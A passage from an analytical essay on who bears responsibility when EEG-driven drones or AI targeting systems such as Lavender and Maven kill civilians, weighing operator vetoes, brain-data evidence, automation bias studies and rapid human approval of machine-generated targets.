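Suppose the soldier now has a half-second veto, so the drone fires one second after the picture appears unless he presses a button. If pressing takes 0.2 seconds, he has 0.8 seconds to recognise the mistake and decide to stop. That should often be enough to tell a rake from a rifle, but he would have little chance of working out whether a man with a real rifle was trying to surrender.

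| Basis for blame | The drone fires at once | The drone waits half a second |
|---|---|---|
| The response expresses his values or training | Weak if he mistook the rake, absent if noise fired the drone | The same for the response, but ignoring an obvious mistake could show indifference |
| He endorsed the response or could have stopped it | None | He is to blame if he noticed the mistake in time and let the drone fire |
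| He knowingly chose to use the device | He is to blame if he knew the risk and could refuse | The same, although a veto he trusted makes the choice more reasonable |

The veto gives the operator some control, but his failure to use it is weak evidence that he accepted the shot. Steinert and colleagues argue that being able to stop an event is not enough to make it a person's action, though failing to stop it may count as an omission. Treating it as an omission would not make prosecution much easier, because the drafters of the Rome Statute could not agree on omissions.

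Whether he stops the shot can also depend on luck. Suppose he takes an average of 0.9 seconds to decide and press, and his times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. He would stop about 69 per cent of the shots he wanted to stop and be too late for the rest. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the worry that people who depend on these interfaces may deserve more blame and punishment than others because of things they can't control, and looks for a way to avoid that result. For this soldier, the sensible solution is to judge whether he was paying attention and tried to stop the shot, since he makes the same effort whether or not he presses in time.

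### What an EEG log can prove

The recording from the EEG cap may not settle who decided to fire. White expected that brain data from the moment of the killing would exist in such cases, unlike in ordinary trials. Gielas suggests that interfaces could also record stress and mental workload, and that these logs might help distinguish errors from deliberate misconduct. Such data could show that a soldier was exhausted or overloaded, but they are much weaker evidence of what he intended.

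The most obvious entry in the log, that the classifier's score passed the threshold, proves almost nothing about what the soldier was thinking. The drone fires only when the score passes the threshold, so every fatal shot would produce the same entry.

Experts could examine the EEG itself for a clear P3b. Finding one would make it more likely that he had recognised something that matched his search, and less likely that noise had fired the drone. It would not distinguish an honest mistake from murder. The odds that he was secretly looking for farmers, compared with the odds that he mistook a rake for a rifle, change as follows:

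$$\text{odds after the log} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{clear P3b} \mid \text{looking for farmers})}{P(\text{clear P3b} \mid \text{mistook the rake})}$$

If the chance of a clear P3b is 80 per cent in both cases, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. A message to a friend about wanting to kill farmers would be far better evidence than the EEG.

Methods that aim to detect intentions directly are also unreliable. White cites an experiment by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues in which a computer predicted with 71 per cent accuracy whether volunteers were about to add or subtract two numbers. Guessing would have been right half the time. The experiment used a brain scanner rather than an EEG cap. An error rate of 29 per cent in a quiet laboratory is far too high for a murder trial.

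The log may be more useful for investigating the classifier. Suppose the soldier sees 1,000 harmless people and mistakes 20 of them for armed men. If the classifier detects 90 per cent of his target responses and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other pictures, it would trigger 18 shots after his mistakes and 49 after he correctly saw that the person was harmless. Nearly three-quarters of the 67 unlawful shots would therefore come from the classifier's errors. Investigators could estimate this share by showing him the pictures again and comparing his considered answers with the log, although knowing that the people had died might change his answers.

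Using brain data in court would also raise questions about the soldier's rights. The Rome Statute protects an accused person from having to testify, and White thinks this probably includes a right to withhold brain data, but he notes that American courts have admitted blood samples taken against a suspect's wishes. He also worries that a defence lawyer who had seen incriminating brain data might be unable to argue for the soldier's innocence without misleading the court. This problem would arise only if the data clearly showed guilt, which an ordinary P300 recording cannot do. Gielas adds that routine recording would intrude on soldiers' thoughts and emotions and might expose them to surveillance or coercion.

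### Dividing the responsibility

In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski discusses devices that both read and stimulate a soldier's brain. He asks whether the soldier, the commander, the manufacturer or the AI would be accountable for a wrongful action after the system misread a signal, and warns that accountability may become diffuse. Investigators can assign accountability more easily if they examine each person's decisions. An AI system cannot be punished in any useful sense or compensate a family, so holding it accountable would mostly help the people who built and deployed it.

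The soldier is responsible for deliberately misusing the weapon, for ignoring a mistake he had time to stop, and for using the drone when he knew it was unsafe and could have refused. He bears little or no blame for an honest mistake, and none for noise he could not have foreseen. The commander is responsible for where and when the drone operates, how much time the soldier gets, and whether to keep using it after the first wrongful deaths. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many civilians the army will risk shooting to hit more fighters, so command should set it rather than leave it to a software default.

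The developer is responsible for testing the system under realistic conditions and reporting its error rates honestly. Accuracy on pictures of armed and unarmed men in a laboratory would give a commander little evidence of how the system would perform in a market or on a farm. If the developer reports a high false-alarm rate and the army uses the drone anyway, most of the blame shifts to the army.

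The state has the broadest responsibility, which can be established without proving anyone's criminal intent. For states that have joined it, Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The farmer's family could therefore have a strong claim against the state even if every individual were acquitted. In practice, they would need a government willing to admit the violation or a court with the power to hear the case.

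Without these distinctions, blame is likely to fall on the soldier. White warns that judging people by how close they were to the killing would put too much responsibility on the operator, who was only the last person involved. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone" because the person takes the blame for the failure of a system he barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. A brain interface makes it easier to blame the soldier because the recording seems to come from inside his mind, and a commander could present it as proof that the soldier chose the target.

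A short veto period could make the problem worse, because the log would record that the soldier "did not abort", which sounds like a decision even if he was 50 milliseconds too late. To prevent this, an army could require a named officer to approve in writing, before each deployment, the threshold, the expected error rate and the length of the delay. Investigators could then question that officer, and not only the soldier, about why the drone could kill a man whom its operator had correctly recognised as a farmer.

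## Rapid human approval of algorithmic targets in Gaza compared with neural confirmation

Israeli intelligence officers told reporters in April 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person a computer system had marked for bombing in Gaza. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied choosing targets this way. No army is publicly known to have approved an attack using an operator's brain signals, but if the officers' account is right, a deliberate human approval can involve as little judgment about the target as a P300 does.

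### A voice check on a computer's target

The claim comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call. It relies on six anonymous officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They described Lavender as a program that learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad members from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold score became potential targets, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000.

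Before the war, the sources said, an officer who wanted approval to kill someone at home had to cross-check the evidence that the target was a senior Hamas member, find out where he lived and establish when he was there. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred people the Lavender program had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers were to treat the program's output much like an order, without having to look at the raw intelligence or find out why it had marked someone.

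For suspected junior militants, the remaining check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer called B. said he listened to the person's voice, spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The 20 seconds covered only the target's identity, and someone still had to examine the expected civilian harm. But according to the sources, the army applied a fixed limit on civilian deaths for each junior militant, at one point 15 or 20, rather than weighing every case individually.

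The voice check could catch only some of the mistakes. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 people are wrongly marked and 20 of those 100 are women. Removing the women would leave 80 wrong targets among 980, lowering the error rate only from 10 to 8.2 per cent.

The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. It applies to the threshold in use when staff took the sample, and B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it had too few targets, which would normally increase the share of mistakes. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that they had included civil defence workers among the examples of Hamas operatives. But nobody has published an error rate for the older method, so the investigation doesn't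 establish that Lavender was less accurate than people working without it.

The sources also disagree about timing. One source, called E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. Others said that automatic approval began about two weeks in and expanded later. It is unclear how many people the army killed after a 20-second check.

### The IDF's reply

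The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024) gives the official reply in full. The IDF said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. It also said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

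Much of the IDF's reply concerns what analysts are required to do, while the officers described what they actually did. Some units may ignore an army's rules, so both accounts could be partly true. But they conflict on whether the IDF uses AI to identify suspected militants. Besides its anonymous sources, +972 Magazine had footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of an AI centre in the Israeli intelligence unit 8200. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. He also said people made the final decisions. The lecture makes the IDF's denial hard to accept as it stands, but it is not evidence that anyone approved targets in 20 seconds.

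Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) compared the two accounts and found that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which could lead to unlawful attacks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argued that the evidence pointed to speed rather than accuracy, but accepted that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems. A later legal analysis from the Lieber Institute treated Israel's use of AI to compile potential targets as fact.

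Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They make the point in a footnote and don't set out the evidence. Their explanation is also compatible with hasty approval, since B. described both a threshold that people set and a check that took seconds.

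The IDF's use of software to help produce targets is reasonably well established. The 20-second checks, near-automatic approvals and 10 per cent error rate remain allegations from people who said they had done the work, and the IDF denies the practice they described.

### Approvals in the Iran war

The United States has used AI on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System helped identify priority targets and choose weapons, and the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In *AI at war in Iran*, Harding (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, as saying that AI had cut work from hours or days to seconds, but that "the final decision is always made by a human".

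Cooper did not say how long that person took, what they could see or how often they refused. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) replayed an interview clip in which Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, compared the war with an earlier one. In the earlier war, he said, 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets. This time, he claimed, one person had planned twice as many in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that leaves about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have reviewed the targets afterwards.

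The number of strikes alone does not show that approval was careless. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks. Spending half an hour on each of 500 targets would take 250 hours, or 25 reviewers working ten-hour shifts, which a large military can provide. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

A strike on the first day of the Iran war suggests that slower human decisions are not necessarily safe. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated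 intelligence.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials blamed people, not AI, for the strike. According to the article, the base was probably on a target list that the military had built over decades and that its lawyers could examine. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but outdated information would have given them little reason to doubt it. If this account is right, several people had time to consider the target and still approved a school because it was missing from their data.

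The cause is not settled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Maven might have drawn on the old list, in which case both accounts could be true. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Even if he is right, that would not show whether the person had examined the target.

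In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, although that does not prove that the AI caused the increase.

### Why people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that it can weaken a user's control over an AI system even when a person has the final say. The user may not look at evidence that contradicts the system, or may look at it and follow the system anyway.

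*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias in about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

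When given AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a little more background and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to increase people's trust in its advice, and further knowledge seems to reduce it. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Taking advice was often sensible, because participants had got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

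In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

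The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. The number of trials suggests another explanation. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and on average four in nine rounds came with AI advice:

$$236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

This is close to the 516 trials they counted, so the count apparently includes trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 45 per cent is therefore poor evidence that people distrust AI.

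The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, and the researchers suggest that military training may explain it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds correct against 52 per cent for the public, although practice scores did not predict the errors in the researchers' model. More importantly, participants in both experiments had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the officers who described Lavender received the machine's answer first and did not have to see the evidence. The officers also worked under pressure to produce targets, while the cadets completed a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit.

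Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This fits B.'s recollection that officers checked Lavender's choices at first and stopped once it was usually right.

But not every hasty approval results from automation bias. If an army orders its officers to accept a program's choices, an officer may do so knowing that it makes mistakes. The fault then lies with whoever gave the order, and training the officer to be more sceptical would not correct it.

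### Three ways to approve the same target

The table compares three ways of approving an attack on a man whom software has marked as a militant: a considered decision, the 20-second check that B. described, and an EEG system that treats the operator's P300 as a "yes". If the IDF's account of its procedures is accurate, its approvals belong in the first column.

| | Considered decision | 20-second approval | EEG confirmation |
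|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the person attending to this case?** | Yes, if she studied the file | To the voice, at least briefly | Probably to the picture, if there is a clear P3b |
| **What could she see?** | The evidence, the place and who else might be there, as far as the data were correct | Not necessarily more than the program's choice and signs of the target's sex | One picture, perhaps for a tenth of a second |
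| **Could she refuse, and did refusals occur?** | Yes, and reviewers can remove protected sites from target lists | Yes, if the voice was a woman's, but the number of refusals is not public | Only by stopping the system or not searching, and there is no record of use in war |
| **Could she give reasons?** | Yes, from the evidence | Only that the program had marked him and he was a man | She could explain what she was looking for, but not why the score passed the threshold |
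| **Is there a record?** | The file and the names of those who approved it | Probably the approval, but no reasoning | The EEG and the score, but no reasoning |

The one advantage of EEG confirmation over the 20-second approval is that it gives better evidence that the officer looked at the picture. An officer can click "approve" without paying attention, and her click will look the same as one from a colleague who studied the file. A clear P3b is evidence that she processed the picture and that it matched what she was looking for.

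A neural response is still useful only if the person is checking for the right thing. In the Lavender check, the officer was listening for a woman's voice. The oddball task also works with sounds, so an EEG cap might well have picked up a P300 when a rare female voice came on the line, which would have been a reason to stop the attack. But any male voice would have passed, including that of the militant's brother.

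The click has a different advantage, because the officer can withhold it. She can recognise a man with a rifle, notice that something is wrong and decide not to click. If she clicks anyway, investigators can ask her why, and she can't blame noise in the recording. With EEG confirmation, the system can count her recognition of the rifle as approval while she is still deciding. A low score doesn't show that she refused either, since the classifier may have missed her response.

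The value of reviewers' power to refuse targets depends on whether they use it. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 per cent of its targets and reviewers reject 1 per cent. Even if every rejection is correct, they catch only a tenth of the mistakes. An army could publish its rejection rate without revealing any individual target, and a rate far below the known error rate would be strong evidence that reviewers were approving targets with little scrutiny.

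Written reasons are less reliable evidence of human judgment than they used to be. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, so a file can contain a full set of reasons that no person thought of or even read. To test whether the approving officer had judged the case, an investigator would have to ask her to defend the decision in her own words.

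B. offered a serious defence of the machine, saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and that everyone he worked with had lost someone on 7 October. Deliberating gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also allows more time for anger to influence the decision. That risk is a good reason to have the machine's evidence available and to involve reviewers from outside the unit, but it does not justify asking a grieving officer to approve a target without any evidence.

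### Using EEG to catch inattentive approvals

A more promising idea is to have the officer approve each target by pressing a button and to use EEG as a check. The system would return the case if her brain activity gave no sign that she had processed the picture, so an EEG error would cause a delay rather than an attack.

The slow pace would help the signal. Frequent targets can shrink the P300, and nearly every case in an approval queue is supposed to be a target, but this shrinkage should not occur with at least 20 seconds between cases.

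Suppose an officer approves 1,000 cases but pays no attention to 300 of them. If the classifier finds a response in 90 per cent of the cases she paid attention to and wrongly finds one in 5 per cent of the others, it would return 285 of the inattentive approvals and 70 of the attentive ones. These rates are invented and probably generous for this use, but even a weaker classifier might catch many lapses without returning too many attentive approvals.

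The main weakness of neural confirmation is that an officer can pay attention without examining the evidence. She would pass if she listened carefully to the voice, even if she never opened the intelligence file. She could also learn to look properly at the picture and ignore the rest. The check would often miss automation bias too. In the aeroplane experiments, people had to look closely enough to answer for themselves, and some still gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

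Brain responses to a real target file are also harder to measure than responses to a stream of pictures. The file may contain a map, a page of text and a recording, so there is no single moment from which to time the response. Eye tracking could show what the officer was looking at, as it did in the Chinese drone experiment, but not whether she understood it.

EEG may be better suited to detecting fatigue, which is one of the purposes of HRL's project with American image analysts. To detect fatigue, a system can average brain activity over many minutes, so noise matters less than when it interprets a single response. The system could end a reviewer's shift before she started approving every target.

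Planting false cases, as engineers could do with analysts who use AI tools, would test judgment more directly. Here the army would plant files with clear evidence that the person is a civilian, and block any attack on them. If the officer examines only half of her cases and approves the rest unread, her chance of correctly rejecting five planted cases in a row is at most

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

This doesn't require an EEG cap, and an officer could not pass by paying close attention to the wrong thing. It would work best if she had to record her own assessment before seeing the program's score, as participants did in the experiments.

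### When the quota is the problem

Some of these faults are specific to the brain signal, and others would affect any method of approval. A perfect EEG system that always detected what the operator had recognised would eliminate false alarms from noise and responses matched to the wrong picture. It would still not have saved the school in Minab, because an operator who believed she was looking at a naval base would have recognised it as one.

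Neural confirmation would not have made much difference to the practices that the Lavender sources described either. One source, B., said that commanders shouted for more targets and lowered the threshold when they ran short. Another said that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The problem extends beyond Gaza. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

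More time would help only if the officer could also see the evidence and reject the target without being punished for missing a quota. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Fifty officers working ten hours a day could complete the longer review in 37 days. Half an hour per person is still short by the prewar standards the sources described. A large intelligence service could probably have done the longer review, but not if commanders wanted the targets that night.

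EEG confirmation looks respectable compared with an officer who checks only for a man's voice, but poor compared with one who studies the file. A commander who tolerates 20-second approvals would probably not use an EEG system to make approvals more careful. The system could instead make them faster, since a single operator viewing one picture a second could confirm all 37,000 targets in a little over ten hours.
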